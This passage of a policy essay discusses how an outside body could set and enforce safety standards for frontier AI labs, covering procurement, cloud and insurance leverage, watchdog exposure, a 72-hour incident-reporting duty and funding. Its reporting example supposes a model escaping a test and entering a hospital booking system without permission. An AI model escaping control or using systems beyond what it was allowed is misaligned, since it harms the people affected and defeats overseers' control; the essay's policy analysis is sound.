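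American courts reached a similar result through copyright law. Three standards organisations sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013 for posting their standards online. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that posting standards that governments had incorporated into law was fair use, at least for a nonprofit that made no money from it. An AI standards body should probably publish its rules free of charge from the start, as the W3C does, and fund itself in other ways. It could still keep its test questions secret.

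### Buyers, suppliers and insurers

Governments can require a standard in their own contracts without new legislation, as they did with accessible software. A 2025 executive order already requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The US government could use the same contract clauses to require an outside safety test.

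A government buyer may want fewer safeguards than the seller does. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Government purchasing would also have little effect on a lab that earns nearly all its money from private customers.

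Cloud companies and chipmakers control something that most labs need, as developers of GPL software do. A cloud company could refuse to rent computers to a lab that had not passed an audit. No cloud company is known to have done this for frontier safety, though labs impose conditions on businesses that build products with their models. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies identify foreign customers who train large models, but it is not known to have finalized the rule.

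Commercial ties make voluntary action unlikely. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, while Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so the companies best placed to refuse would damage their own investments by doing so. Google also has its own data centres and doesn't need anyone's permission to train a model. Customers could also apply pressure. Roberts and Ziosi describe how a dominant retailer can make its suppliers obtain certificates, but they doubt this would work well for AI, because labs sell to every industry and no single buyer dominates.

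Insurers could charge a lab more if it fails an inspection, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with power plants. A San Francisco start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began offering insurance in 2025 for AI agents that pass tests against its own standard. Other insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. These exclusions might help a standard, because a company without cover has a reason to ask what would make it insurable.

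Insurance works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a lab worth $300 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. A fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year. But the lab cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $300 million a year, and it has no financial reason to pay the full premium. Few insurers could pay such a claim anyway. American law has dealt with this problem in nuclear power since 1957 by requiring operators to carry insurance and limiting their total liability. Legislators would have to do something similar for AI and decide who pays for damage above the limit.

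### Exposure

Evaluators, journalists and employees can expose a breach without anyone's permission, as security researchers do when they publish a flaw. METR and the Future of Life Institute already publish critical assessments of labs. Exposure is probably more effective if it also creates legal trouble. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the group said OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

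No penalty is known. The dispute shows how a vague rule makes public exposure less effective, since people who cannot tell whether a company broke its promise have little reason to stop using its product. Secrecy also makes exposure less effective, because much of the evidence METR relies on is never made public. And a lab's customers may not care, as when Meta kept calling Llama open source.

### A 72-hour reporting duty

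A duty to report serious incidents is one of the easier standards to write, because nobody has to measure a model's abilities. For example, an outside body could propose that a lab must notify a regulator within 72 hours after a person or monitoring program first records that one of the lab's models has entered a computer system without the owner's permission.

The reporting deadline depends heavily on which event starts the clock. Suppose a model escapes from a test on Monday at 9:00 and gets into a hospital's booking system. A monitor flags it ten minutes later, an engineer reads the alert on Wednesday, and the lab's lawyers conclude on Tuesday of the next week that the access was unauthorised. The proposed rule starts the clock when the monitor flags the incident, so the report is due on the first Thursday at 9:10. If the clock started when the lab "determined" that an incident had occurred,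 the report would not be due until Friday of the second week.

The rule would require labs to change their practices by having staff read alerts at weekends and by admitting embarrassing failures before they understand them. OpenAI's handling of the Medicare incident showed that labs do not always report promptly when reporting is voluntary.

A breach is harder for an outsider to detect. The hospital may never notice the intrusion, or may not know which company's model was responsible. An evaluator with access to the lab's records could compare a random sample of alerts with the reports the lab filed. Anthropic's staff found the company's fourth incident while preparing files for METR, which suggests that such checks would find cases the lab had missed. The body would also have to require labs to run monitors and keep the records, because a lab could otherwise avoid the duty by not looking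 for incidents.

Someone must then be able to act on a breach of the rule. The European Commission and California's attorney general have that power under the existing reporting rules, but those rules allow more than 72 hours for most incidents. A hospital could also sue over the intrusion itself. Public buyers could write the 72-hour deadline into their contracts, which would give the rule some force before any legislature adopted it. The labs should help with the drafting, because only they know what their monitors record, but they shouldn't make the final decision on which incidents count.

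Whether a lab complies will depend largely on the expected cost of not reporting an incident. Suppose reporting would cost it $5 million in lost business, and an unreported incident has a 20% chance of being discovered. With a penalty of $1 million, the maximum for a violation of SB 53, the expected cost of not reporting is $200,000. Even if discovery were certain, reporting would cost more. Under the European formula, a lab with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, which makes the expected cost $120 million. But if regulators typically imposed 1% of the maximum, the expected cost would fall to $1.2 million, again less than the cost of reporting. These figures exclude the damage to a lab's reputation if the public learns that it hid an attack on a hospital, which might well exceed the fine.

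### Paying for a body that labs do not control

Most sources of funding can make a standards body less independent or its income less secure. A body that sells certificates has a reason to please the companies that buy them, and one that relies on membership fees loses income when a lab resigns. Donors have paid for much of the free software for DNA screening, but they can lose interest. Governments can let a contract run out, as almost happened with the catalogue of software flaws. METR does not accept payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them.

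A compulsory levy would avoid some of these problems. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, once relied partly on donations from accounting firms and other companies. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress replaced the donations with a fee that listed companies must pay, so a company that dislikes a new rule can no longer withhold its contribution. If the labs covered by an AI standard had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.05% would raise $50 million a year. That would pay 100 specialists $300,000 each and leave $20 million for computers and other costs. A legislature could still cut the levy under pressure from the labs, so a mixture of levy, grants and donations would be safer than relying on any one of them.

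Drafting committee members without company backing also need funding. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid company delegates who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries. The EU already pays consumer, environmental and trade union groups to help write European standards, and could extend this funding to AI safety researchers.

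Staff who understand frontier models will often have worked at a lab or hope to. The body could require them to sell their shares, keep them away from decisions about a recent employer, and make them wait a year before joining a lab they had assessed. Rules this strict would put off some good candidates, particularly if the labs pay several times as much. Even a well-funded body with independent staff would need access to unreleased models and internal records. Unless the law guarantees that access, a lab that dislikes an assessment can refuse to cooperate with the next one.
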